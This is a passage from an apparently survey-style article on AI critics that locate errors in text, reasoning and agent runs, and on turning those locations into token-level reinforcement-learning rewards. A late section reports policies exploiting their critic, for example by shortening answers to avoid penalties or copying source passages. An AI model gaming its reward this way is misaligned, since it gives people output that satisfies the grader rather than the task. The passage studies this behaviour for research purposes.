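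Human annotators did no better than the models' rate of 49.5%. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 human marks on the texts about structured data and rated 49 correct, compared with 52 of 108 model marks on the same kind of text. The annotators were online workers, not experts, though only 50 of 230 applicants had passed the qualifying test. Only the models' marks came with explanations, which may have made them easier to accept. Kasner and colleagues also sampled the models' marks evenly across error types, so the rates don't show how often a typical mark is right.

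The human annotators had marked only 51% of the text that the models correctly marked as errors, and only 24% if the type of error also had to match. Judging the models only by their agreement with the annotators would have counted about half of this correctly marked text as false alarms.

### Native speakers check both sides

*JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors, includes this kind of check in its design. Researchers from KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia collected 1,050 model-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. One Indonesian story uses the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesian readers would associate it with funerals and spirits.

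Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked errors in each text. Each speaker then checked the other's marks, and both checked the models' marks. An error entered the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. The table gives the lowest and highest average agreement rates among the seven country-language combinations.

| Who made the mark | Reviewers agreed (%) |
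|---|---|
| Native speaker | 64–87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84–91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86–93 |

The models found many errors that people had overlooked. In the Bengali texts, people marked an average of 2.9 errors per text, while GPT-5.1 marked 6.6 and Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5. Reviewers agreed with about 91% of Gemini's marks, although scoring against the original human marks alone would have counted most of them as mistakes.

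The models' higher rates don't prove that they are more accurate than native speakers, because models and people tended to mark different kinds of errors. The researchers call surface or easily verified errors, such as a wrong word or fact, "thin", and errors that take cultural judgement to recognize, as with the jasmine, "thick". Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of Gemini's and 24.0% of GPT-5.1's. Reviewers agree more easily about a wrong word than about a thick error. Agreement with human marks was lowest for texts about the United States, where 69.7% of the errors people found were thick, and highest for Bengali texts, where 36.1% were. Reviewers also saw the explanation attached to each mark, and relying too much on well-written explanations could have raised the models' rates.

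The researchers then tested ten models against the 7,470 confirmed errors. A mark counted as a match if the words it shared with a confirmed error made up more than a fifth of the words covered by the two together. A model that marks only one word of a twelve-word error therefore gets no credit, but it would get credit under the rule in Thellmann and colleagues' study, so F1 scores from the two studies are not comparable.

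| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The answer key probably favors Google's and OpenAI's models, because earlier models from the same families found many of the errors in it. When the researchers kept only errors that people had found, the highest recall of any model was 0.48, so every model missed more than half of them.

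F1 fell much further. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 dropped from 0.51 to 0.25, although its recall fell only from 0.55 to 0.46. Those figures imply that its precision fell from 0.46 to about 0.17. The model's marks were the same in both calculations, but the second no longer counted errors that only models had found and native speakers had then confirmed. Any study that uses only human marks as its answer key is open to the same distortion, though the size of the distortion will depend on how much the annotators missed.

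Even the full set of confirmed errors leaves out those that neither the two people nor the two models noticed and those that reviewers disagreed about, so some of the marks that lowered a model's precision may have been correct. Thick errors are the most likely to be missing, since reviewers seem to disagree about them more often. They were also the hardest for the models to find. Among the six best models, recall ranged from 0.36 to 0.72 for plain language mistakes and from 0.19 to 0.31 for missing cultural context.

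Describing the types of error in the prompt, with examples of each, helped a little. For Gemma 4 31B, recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 while precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Some of the extra marks that lowered precision could also be real errors, but only another round of checking by native speakers would show how many.

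## Comparisons and causal tests: faulty steps in reasoning and agent runs

Later steps in a mathematical solution use earlier results, so one mistake can make everything after it wrong, whereas a wrong word in a translation usually doesn't affect the next sentence. Mistakes can also carry forward in an agent run, the record of a language model carrying out a task by taking actions, such as searching files or changing a booking, and reading the results. A critic of this kind of work has to identify the step that went wrong, but "the step that went wrong" can mean two different things.

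### The first wrong step and the decisive error

The task in tests of reasoning is usually to find the first wrong step. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of logic and science problems, explains that this is because it is hard to decide whether a step is wrong when it uses the result of an earlier wrong step. If a solution claims that 7 × 8 = 54 and then adds 6 to get 60, the multiplication is clearly wrong, but people may disagree about whether the addition is wrong too.

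For agent runs, researchers more often look for the error that caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of a decisive error from an earlier benchmark, Who&When. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed, assuming that the earlier steps stayed the same and the later ones went correctly. The critical error is the earliest decisive error.

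In one of their examples, an airline's agent helps a customer change a booking. At step 9 it ignores the customer's preferred hours when searching for flights, but it soon finds a suitable one. At step 13 it leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin class on every flight in a booking. Payment then fails, and after several more attempts the agent transfers the customer to a human operator. The annotators chose step 25 as the critical error. The earlier mistakes did not cause the failure, and the later payment errors happened only because the agent was pursuing an impossible plan.

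Most wrong steps are like the one at step 9. Three annotators found 381 wrong steps in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run. Of the wrong steps other than the critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect on later steps. So even if every error a critic names is real, those errors may not explain why the run failed.

### How far judges agree on the place

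Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini to find the first wrong step in solutions that other models had written one step at a time. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases. Their choices were within one step of each other in 74% of cases and within two steps in 85%. The 85% figure is generous, since a margin of two steps either side can cover half of a ten-step solution. For solutions written as continuous text, agreement was only 58% with a margin of 10% of the solution's length.

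Samanta and colleagues used these judgements as a reference but caution that the judgements are a consensus of models, not ground truth. The location of the error seems to matter. When a model restarted its solution from before the reference error, it reached the right answer two to four times as often as when the error stayed in the text. Some of that difference may arise because models locate errors more accurately in problems they find easier.

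People can agree much more closely when runs are short. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark the critical error in 400 customer service runs, averaging 29 steps, and in software runs averaging 120 steps. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for software.

The software figure is inflated because it covers only 86 of the 110 runs that the annotators marked. Qi and colleagues dropped the other 24, in which no two annotators chose the same step. In the remaining runs, two annotators chose the same step 66.7% of the time, which is equivalent to about 52% across all 110.

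The annotators also saw suggestions from three models before deciding. These models received the correct task specification and details of the failure, such as the failing software tests. In a separate test, the same models received only the run and the fact that it had failed. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that matched the annotators' majority label.

| Model | Customer service, with details | Customer service, run only | Software, with details | Software, run only |
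|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8 | 52.5 | 31.4 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5 | 45.3 | 48.8 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 55.8 | 10.5 |

The suggestions often differed from the final label, so the annotators did not simply copy any one model. But all three annotators saw the same suggestions, which could have raised their agreement with each other and with the models. That may also explain part of the gap between the columns with and without details. The "run only" columns are closer to a critic's normal task.

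### Scores on ProcessBench, Who&When and TRAIL

ProcessBench scores a critic by an F1 that combines how often it finds the first wrong step in a faulty solution with how often it accepts a correct solution, rather than the usual precision and recall. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with an F1 of 79.2 on school mathematics and 51.4 on olympiad problems.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses the school problems to test a method that separates the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began. With the best of four underlying models, the method found the first wrong step in 80.7% of faulty solutions and accepted 95.3% of correct ones, an F1 of about 87. A simpler check of the whole solution with the same model found just as many first errors but accepted only 79.3% of correct solutions.

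Who&When contains 184 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents that used GPT-4o. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a critic can name the right agent but the wrong step, because the same agent may act many times. The benchmark therefore scores the agent and the step separately. Qi and colleagues tested how often models from early 2026 identified the correct step. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 46.8% of the automatically generated runs, which average 9 steps, and in 27.6% of the hand-crafted ones, which average 52. GPT-5.4 found it in 28.6% and 13.8%, respectively.

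TrajDebug, Qi and colleagues' method, first lists errors that it can support with quotations from the run. It then checks whether the agent repaired each one and chooses the critical error from those that still mattered at the end. With an open Qwen3 model, it found the critical error in 24.4% of the 86 software runs, compared with 17.4% when they simply prompted the same model, a difference of six runs.

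Better localization made only a small practical difference. When an agent retried its failed tasks, its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 87.3% with feedback from a simple prompt, and to 88.9% with feedback from TrajDebug. Some of both gains may have come from the second attempt itself.

TRAIL, the third benchmark, has 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 143 of them. GPT-4o never named the exact faulty step and came within two steps of it in 18% of runs. Always guessing the middle step was right in 10% of the information-retrieval runs and 3% of the software runs. This result is mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4o is old and saw only the name, status and attributes of each step.

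The comparison with guessing is useful for any model because errors can cluster in predictable places. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first step, so a critic that always blamed the first step would correctly locate that share of them without reading the runs.

### Restarting the agent to find where it failed

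All of these scores compare one reader's judgement with another's. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested judgements against the agent's own chance of success. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B to fix bugs in real software, with a limit of 100 steps. They studied failures on tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts, because on a hopeless task there is no step where the agent loses its chance. The procedure had three parts:

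1. A program repeats the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software and discards the run if the results differ. This removed about a quarter of the runs.
2. The agent resumes from a chosen step with its original history and remaining step budget. The share of these continuations that pass the task's tests is an estimate of V(t), the chance of success after step t. The researchers ran 8 continuations at regular intervals and up to 32 where V seemed to fall.
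3. For each step that one of the main judges blamed, the agent resumes at least 16 times from just before it and 16 times from just after it.

The drop at step t is V(t−1) − V(t). In one run, the agent had confirmed a spacing bug in a plotting library and was reading the right part of the code. Of 32 continuations from step 5, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided the problem lay in a different part of the code and searched for that part instead. None of the 32 continuations from step 6 succeeded. Three models attributed the failure to step 17, where the agent first fully stated its wrong diagnosis, and OpenAI's o3 attributed it to step 49, a test run.

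Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs, using 15,576 continuations. The main judges were four OpenAI models, which each named the earliest mistake in every run or answered that there was none. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human software engineer did the same for 30 of the runs. All six also judged 10 successful runs without being told the outcome.

| Judge | Steps blamed in failed runs | At the largest drop | No drop at the blamed step | Successful runs blamed |
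|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 3 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 3 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 1 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 34 | 0 | 26 of 34 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 1 | 9 of 12 measured | 0 of 10 |
| Human | 23 | 2 | 5 of 10 measured | 1 of 10 |

The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at the blamed step for 66% of the four main judges' labels. The result was similar for a second, weaker agent, with no drop at 63% of the steps measured. The human seldom blamed a successful run but was not clearly better at finding the drop, though ten measured labels from one person are too few for a firm comparison.

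The low counts in the "largest drop" column are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over many steps, and no single drop made up half of the loss. In simulations, the researchers' own procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. A fairer measure of the judges is the share of the total loss that fell within one step of the blamed step. This share was 16% for the two GPT-6 models, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step.

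The "no drop" results are also noisy for any single step, because 16 continuations on each side can reliably reveal only a large drop, of about 0.3. But large drops were rare overall, since only 4 of the 95 different steps that the main judges blamed had a measured drop of 0.2 or more.

A step can also be a decisive error without causing a large drop in V(t). V(t) depends on what this agent usually does, whereas the definition in Who&When depends on what would happen if a correct action replaced the wrong one. Suppose an agent misreads a file at step 10 and from then on has a 95% chance of writing the wrong fix at step 20. When it writes that fix, its chance of success falls by at most 5 points, because most of the loss came at step 10. But a correct fix at step 20 would have saved the run. A critic that blames step 20 has found a real error that a programmer could use, but it has missed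 the earlier misreading that made that error likely.

That distinction matters when a system decides whether to restart a run. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the best measured point would raise the agent's success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting whenever a judge found a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points. The comparison favors the measured points because it assumes that restarting at them never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. The result for the judges is lower partly because they did interrupt such runs.

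### One model checking another

In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to locate errors on a larger scale. Without seeing the correct answers, the model marked 3,197 errors in wrong solutions by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and proposed a minimal repair for each. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many subjects.

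GPT-6.1 Sol then checked a sample of 48 and confirmed 42 of the locations (87.5%). It accepted the repairs for 33 of those 42 (78.6%). Even if every check was right, the sample is small enough that the 95% interval for the share of correct locations runs from roughly 75% to 94%.

The larger problem is that the two models may make the same mistakes. OpenAI built both, and in the study by Shen and colleagues they gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs. Each also reported an error in 8 of the 10 successful runs. If only 70% of the locations GPT-6 Astra marked were real errors, and GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed all of these plus 60% of the false ones, it would confirm 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 88%, almost exactly the observed rate. The audit also can't reveal errors that GPT-6 Astra missed, because GPT-6.1 Sol checked only the locations GPT-6 Astra had marked. Experts who independently marked some of the solutions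 could measure both kinds of mistake.

Li and colleagues also tested whether correcting an error led to a correct solution. They first used puzzles in which a program could identify the first wrong step with certainty. In 767 failed attempts by small models, resuming from just before the error succeeded 16.5% of the time, and correcting that step before resuming raised the rate to 45.4%.

The effect was much smaller when GPT-6 Astra located and repaired the errors. Across 2,478 usable cases, success rose from about 5.9% to 9.7%. The gains were larger on GPQA-Diamond for errors that the model tended to repeat when asked about that step alone. Repairing these raised Qwen's success from 17.1% to 41.5%, though in only 41 cases.

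A marked error may be correctly located even if repairing it doesn't lead to a correct solution. GPT-6 Astra marked more than four errors per wrong solution on average, and repairing a later one leaves the earlier ones in place. The model may also be unable to finish a hard problem even from a correct starting point.

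## Reinforcement learning experiments: turning located errors into token and span rewards

A developer who knows where an answer goes wrong can restart it from that point, or use the location in training to make the policy less likely to write the faulty words. DeepSeekMath-V2's critic lists the problems in a proof, but the policy receives a single score. Other methods assign a reward to the faulty words themselves.

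### From a quotation to a reward

The conversion takes four steps:

1. The critic quotes the faulty text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, train a critic that writes a critique and then lists "good spans" and "poor spans" copied from the answer.
2. A program searches the answer for each quotation and finds the tokens it covers. The model that finds the errors may split words into tokens differently from the policy, so Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, give every token of a word the same reward.
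3. The program turns each mark into a number. Text2Grad uses +1 for tokens in good spans, −1 for those in poor spans and 0 for the rest. Other methods use different numbers for minor and major errors.
4. The program adds these numbers to the final reward for the whole answer, if there is one.

In general, the reward at token t is:

r_t = a·R·[t = T] + b·Σ m(s)·[t ∈ s] − β·log(π(y_t) / π₀(y_t))

- R is the final reward. The bracket [t = T] equals 1 at the last token, T, and 0 everywhere else.
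- The sum runs over the marked spans. For each span s, m(s) is the number for its severity, and [t ∈ s] equals 1 if token t lies inside it and 0 otherwise.
- The weights a and b set the relative importance of the final reward and the marks.
- The last term keeps the policy close to its starting point. It compares the probability that the policy now gives to the token y_t with the probability π₀ that it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

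If every token in a span receives m(s), a longer quotation gets a larger total penalty. When one token is wrong and the critic quotes the whole ten-token sentence, the total penalty is ten times what it would be if the critic quoted only the wrong token, and nine tenths of it falls on correct tokens. Wu and colleagues avoided this by giving one reward per sentence or part of a sentence, at its last token.

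### A ten-token example

For each token t, the training algorithm usually adds up the rewards from t to the end, a sum called the return, instead of using r_t alone, because an early token can affect what comes later. For a ten-token answer with an error at tokens 5 and 6, the table compares a single final reward of −1 with a reward of −0.5 on each faulty token, leaving out the β term.

| Tokens | Return with one final reward | Return with rewards on the error |
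|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 7 to 10 | −1 | 0 |

Locating the error removes the penalty from the tokens after it, but tokens 1 to 4 are penalized as much as before. The algorithm cannot determine whether they led to the error or only came before it.

A baseline reduces this problem. The algorithm subtracts the expected return at that point from the actual return, and the difference, called the advantage, determines how the token's probability changes. Suppose the policy makes this error in half of its answers, whichever correct words it starts with, and otherwise writes a perfect answer. The expected return before token 5 is then −0.5. Tokens 1 to 4 have an advantage of −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 in a flawed answer and +0.5 in a perfect one, and these cancel out over many answers. The advantages at token 5 don't cancel out, because the wrong token always gets −0.5 and the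 right one always gets +0.5.

With an exact baseline, though, the single final reward would give the same advantages. Once the policy has written the wrong fifth token, the expected return drops to −1, so tokens 6 to 10 have an advantage of −1 − (−1) = 0. Located rewards help because real baselines are inexact. With only final rewards, a value function has to learn which words predict a bad score, whereas the critic's marks supply that information directly.

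Wang and colleagues give another reason to place rewards at the error. PPO usually discounts rewards with distance. With a typical factor of 0.95 per token, a final reward has 36% of its strength 20 tokens earlier, so a reward placed on an error there would be about 2.8 times as strong. Their calculation omits the value function, which can carry some of the information back to earlier tokens.

### Marks from people, critics and rewriters

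The 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues is the comparison point for later work. The policy was T5-large, a small model even then, and it answered questions using passages from a text collection. Human workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information, and a separate reward model learned to detect each of these three kinds of error. The first two reward models return +1 for each stretch of text without an error and −1 for each stretch with one, while the third scores the whole answer.

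The same workers also compared whole answers, which supplied the data for an ordinary RLHF policy. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, so the two approaches required roughly equal human labor. Marking errors made better use of that time in one respect, since the reward model for missing information predicted human judgements correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with only 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences.

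Cao, Shu and colleagues (January 2024) replaced the human marks with a prompted critic in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*. Their method, RELC, gives the critic a task description, three examples, the policy's text and, optionally, the final reward. In one setup GPT-3.5 marked text by GPT-2, and in another Llama 2 marked its own text. When the task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, tokens in positive phrases received +1 and tokens in negative phrases −1. The researchers multiplied these rewards by 0.2 and added the final reward from a sentiment classifier. They also tested the method on reducing toxic language and on summarizing Reddit posts.

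Cao and colleagues tested whether the location of the marks mattered by giving rewards to the same share of tokens, chosen at random. In the toxicity task, these random rewards did not improve learning.

A model can also locate errors by correcting them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, published a method called RLMEC in the same month. They had Claude 2 find the first wrong step in faulty solutions and rewrite each solution with as few changes as possible, then trained a smaller model to do the same. Because this rewriter changes only what it must, it gives a low probability to tokens that need replacing and a high probability to the others. The reward for a token is that probability minus 0.5, with limits:

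| Rewriter's probability for the token | Probability − 0.5 | Reward in a wrong solution | Reward in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.1 | 0 |

In a wrong solution, RLMEC penalizes only suspect tokens, by at most 0.1. It also multiplies each token's update by that token's own reward instead of the return, so in the ten-token example it would penalize tokens 5 and 6 but not the first four. The disadvantage is that an early decision goes unpenalized even if it made the error likely. The policy also learns to imitate the corrected solutions, with extra weight on the changed tokens. Chen and colleagues report that RLMEC mostly outperformed other training methods on question answering and mathematics with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the imitation may account for part of the gain.

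RLMEC's rewriter needs a reference solution, and later work suggests that a reference alone would not locate the error. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, two Qwen2.5 models rescored the tokens of their own faulty solutions with either the reference solution or a critique by GPT-5 added to the prompt. People had labelled the first wrong step in each solution. For both models, the change in token probabilities was concentrated at that step with the critique but not with the reference. This offers a way to convert a critique into token-level training without matching quotations.

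Text2Grad goes back to locating errors by quoting the answer. GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, then writes a critique and marks the spans that the critique supports, and Llama 3.1 8B learns to do the same. Fewer than 2.5% of the quoted spans failed to match the answer. In one example, a Python function has to decide whether two strings of parentheses can form a balanced string in either order. The critic marks the loop and explains that the code never checks both orders, information that a single reward of −2 doesn't give the policy.

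### Severity as a number

Human evaluators of translations commonly count a minor error as 1 point, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 25. Ramos and colleagues tested whether these weights also work as rewards for training a model to translate from English to French. The error detector xCOMET marked the errors.

The table shows five ways of mapping severity to a reward. The middle columns give the sum of the token rewards for an invented ten-token translation, in which two tokens form a major error, if the policy leaves the error in, drops the erroneous phrase or corrects it. These sums are based on the assumption that xCOMET doesn't flag the missing phrase. The last column gives the trained policy's score on COMET22, another automatic measure of translation quality. The score was 86.01 before reinforcement learning.

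| Correct / minor / major / critical | Error left in | Phrase dropped | Phrase corrected | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 4 / 2 / 1 | 68 | 64 | 80 | 87.17 |
| 0 / −1 / −5 / −25 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 85.97 |
| −1 / −2 / −4 / −8 | −16 | −8 | −10 | 85.90 |
| 1 / −1 / −1 / −1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 85.87 |
| 25 / 5 / 1 / 0 | 202 | 200 | 250 | 82.20 |

Only the first mapping, which the researchers designed themselves, improved the translations by this measure; the evaluators' usual numbers did not. In the example, those numbers would not reward the policy more for correcting a phrase than for dropping it, and the third mapping would reward dropping it more.

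These incentives don't explain why the last mapping did far worse than the first, since both rank the three choices in the same order. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to the first mapping's gradual steps between severity levels, since abrupt changes in reward can make training unstable. They tested the mappings on one model and one language pair, so the best numbers may differ for other models and language pairs.

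### Gains over a single final reward

The table compares policies trained with rewards on located errors with policies trained with a single reward at the end. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference summary. The single-reward figure for translation is calculated from the reported difference.

| Work and task | Measure | Single reward | Located rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, toxicity | Worst of 4 samples, on average (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.081 |
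| Wu and colleagues, question answering | Sentences that the reward model accepted as factual (%) | 78.1 | 81.6 |
| Cao and colleagues, toxicity (Llama 2) | Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 (%) | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| Ramos and colleagues, translation | Human rating out of 100 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, summaries | ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| Wang and colleagues, code | Problems solved, average of four tests (%) | 62.5 | 66.1 |

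The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues is the clearest test of reward timing. An automatic detector scored the text after each sentence, and each sentence was rewarded by how much toxicity had fallen since the previous one. These rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, so the total depends on the finished text in the same way as a single reward given at the end, and only the timing differs.

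Ramos and colleagues made a similar comparison by averaging the token rewards into one reward per sentence. For English to German, the policy trained on token rewards scored 88.27 on COMET22, and the one trained on their average scored 87.10. Human ratings were less clear. Two translators rated token-level and sentence-level training about equally on 200 short texts. The 2.3-point advantage in the table comes from a second set with longer texts, where the gap grew with length, as expected from the reasoning behind located rewards.

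Many of the other gains were measured with the same automatic measures that supplied the training reward. In the summarization experiment by Cao and colleagues, the reward model's score rose from 3.25 to 3.88, but ROUGE-L fell from 22.1 to 20.2. Human raters still preferred the new summaries for coverage, coherence and factual accuracy. In question answering, people preferred answers from the policy trained on located errors in 30.5% of comparisons and answers from the ordinary RLHF policy in 24.5%, with ties in the rest.

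A fair comparison also has to include the computing power the critic uses, because the developer could have used it for more training. Cao and colleagues plotted toxicity results for Llama 2 against the total number of arithmetic operations, and the policy with the critic did better for the same number of operations. This is strong evidence for that task, but the texts were short, and a toxic phrase is easier to spot than a flaw in a proof. Wu and colleagues found that training for question answering took only about 1% longer, because their reward models give scores without writing critiques.

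### Located errors in GRPO

GRPO makes the problem of misplaced blame worse. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) describes how GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and gives answer i the advantage A_i = (R_i − μ)/(σ + ε), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the answer receives the same A_i. If two of four answers contain the error from the ten-token example and score −1 while the other two score 0, all ten tokens in the flawed answers get an advantage of almost exactly −1. Adding the critic's marks to R_i would not help because the sum would erase their location, so the marks have to change the advantages of individual tokens.

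*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a process reward model to do this. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), the model finds the first wrong step in a failed solution, and training rewards everything before that step and penalizes everything from it onward. The next table shows how four methods would treat the ten-token answer, before any value-function baseline is subtracted.

| Method | Tokens 1–4 | Tokens 5–6 (error) | Tokens 7–10 |
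|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Returns from rewards on the error | Penalty | Penalty | No effect |
| RLMEC | No effect | Penalty | No effect |
| *Save the Good Prefix* | Reward | Penalty | Penalty |

Rewarding the correct beginning makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones. But *Know When to Stop* argues that splitting a solution into two parts can't represent one that changes its answer several times. If the policy makes a mistake, repairs it and then fails for another reason, the method would penalize the repair. This may happen often, since agents repaired most of their less serious mistakes in the runs that Qi and colleagues examined.

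Correct text in a low-scoring answer should not be penalized, even when nobody has located the first error. *CriPO* (2026) uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. It asks a model to remove whatever makes a low-scoring answer meet a given criterion. The tokens that express the desired behavior are those to which this model assigns a low probability, and in some cases the method replaces their negative advantage with a small positive one.

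For agents, *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests CriticSearch, in which GPT-5.4-mini reviews each attempt afterwards and labels its actions. The advantage is 0.75 times the usual GRPO value plus 0.25 times the critic's. If both ran from −1 to +1, a good action in a failed attempt would get 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5 and a bad one would get −1, so training would still discourage the good action, but less strongly. When the critic's output is invalid or a program can't match it to tokens, the entire group reverts to ordinary GRPO.

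The researchers applied CriticSearch only to groups with one, two or three successful attempts, because reviewing every attempt would have taken too many calls to the critic. GRPO can't learn from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the rewards are equal. A critic could still distinguish better actions from worse ones in such a group, but this setup doesn't use it there. The paper also compares CriticSearch with a version of GRPO that samples a different number of attempts to match the computing budget. Most earlier work on located rewards lacks this comparison.

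### Misplaced marks

Some criticisms don't apply to any specific span of text. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's fear of rejection, but the listed poor spans include "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Neither phrase caused the omission, and making them less likely would not add the missing information. Wu and colleagues handled omissions better by scoring completeness once for the whole answer.

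Poorly chosen span labels can produce a worse policy than training with a single reward. When GPT-4o marked spans without first reasoning and writing a critique, the resulting policy solved 59.2% of the programming problems, compared with 62.5% for single-reward training and 61.1% for the model before any of this training. Skipping the reasoning and critique also lowered the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 34.7% to 28.6%, below the 32.4% for a single reward. Labeling about 70% of tokens instead of 30%, including many words such as "the", lowered ROUGE-L on summaries from 0.291 to 0.196.

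Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall here, because a false mark pushes the policy in the wrong direction, while a missed error only goes uncorrected. But their results show that training can tolerate many false marks. On general questions, GPT-4o agreed with only 46% of the tokens that their critic marked as poor, and the policy still improved. Similarly, the largest version of xCOMET agreed poorly with linguists in the study by Thellmann and colleagues, yet rewards from a smaller version improved translations. If false marks fall on different words each time, they may largely cancel out over thousands of answers.

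### Policies that adapt to the critic

Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, and the policy can learn to exploit them. The simplest way to avoid criticism is to write less. Wu and colleagues varied the weight of the reward model that penalizes irrelevant text and kept the other two weights fixed:

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Accepted as relevant (%) | Accepted as factual (%) | Completeness score |
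|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5 | 86.0 | 0.241 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.139 |
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7 | 76.0 | −0.231 |

A heavier penalty made the answers shorter and less complete. They also became less factual, apparently because the policy stopped drawing on the passages. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which raised the average length to 179. A critic that reports only errors would need to be combined with something like the completeness score, because otherwise an empty answer could score highest.

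Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them concerned background information. The model sometimes accepted background that people had rejected, and sometimes the reverse. A policy trained on this model's output would learn to match its judgments of useful background instead of the reader's.

An evaluation can miss biases in the training signal if the evaluator shares them. In Text2Grad, GPT-4o supplied the span labels, and GPT-4, one of the judges, preferred the new summaries to those from ordinary training. In RELC's toxicity task, the detector that supplied the final reward also scored the finished policy. Both results may be right, but human ratings or program tests are better evidence because they don't come from the training signal.

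### Which reward errors do harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how wrong rewards affect policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. In the simplest version of its model, the quantity that determines an answer's probability grows at the rate π(y)·(r(y) − V), where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. How fast this quantity grows therefore depends on how probable the answer already is as well as on how high its reward is.

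Suppose the best answer earns 1 but has a probability of 0.1%, a fairly good one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all others earn −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The best answer grows at a rate of 0.001 × 1.82 and the fairly good one at 0.1 × 1.62, about 89 times as fast. The policy can then settle on the fairly good answer and take an extremely long time to leave it. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability shrinks.

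From this they derive which errors matter:

| Reward error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| A common bad answer gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| An answer other than the best gets a wrong reward that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong reward | Negligible |
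| A common, fairly good answer gets a low reward | Can speed up training |

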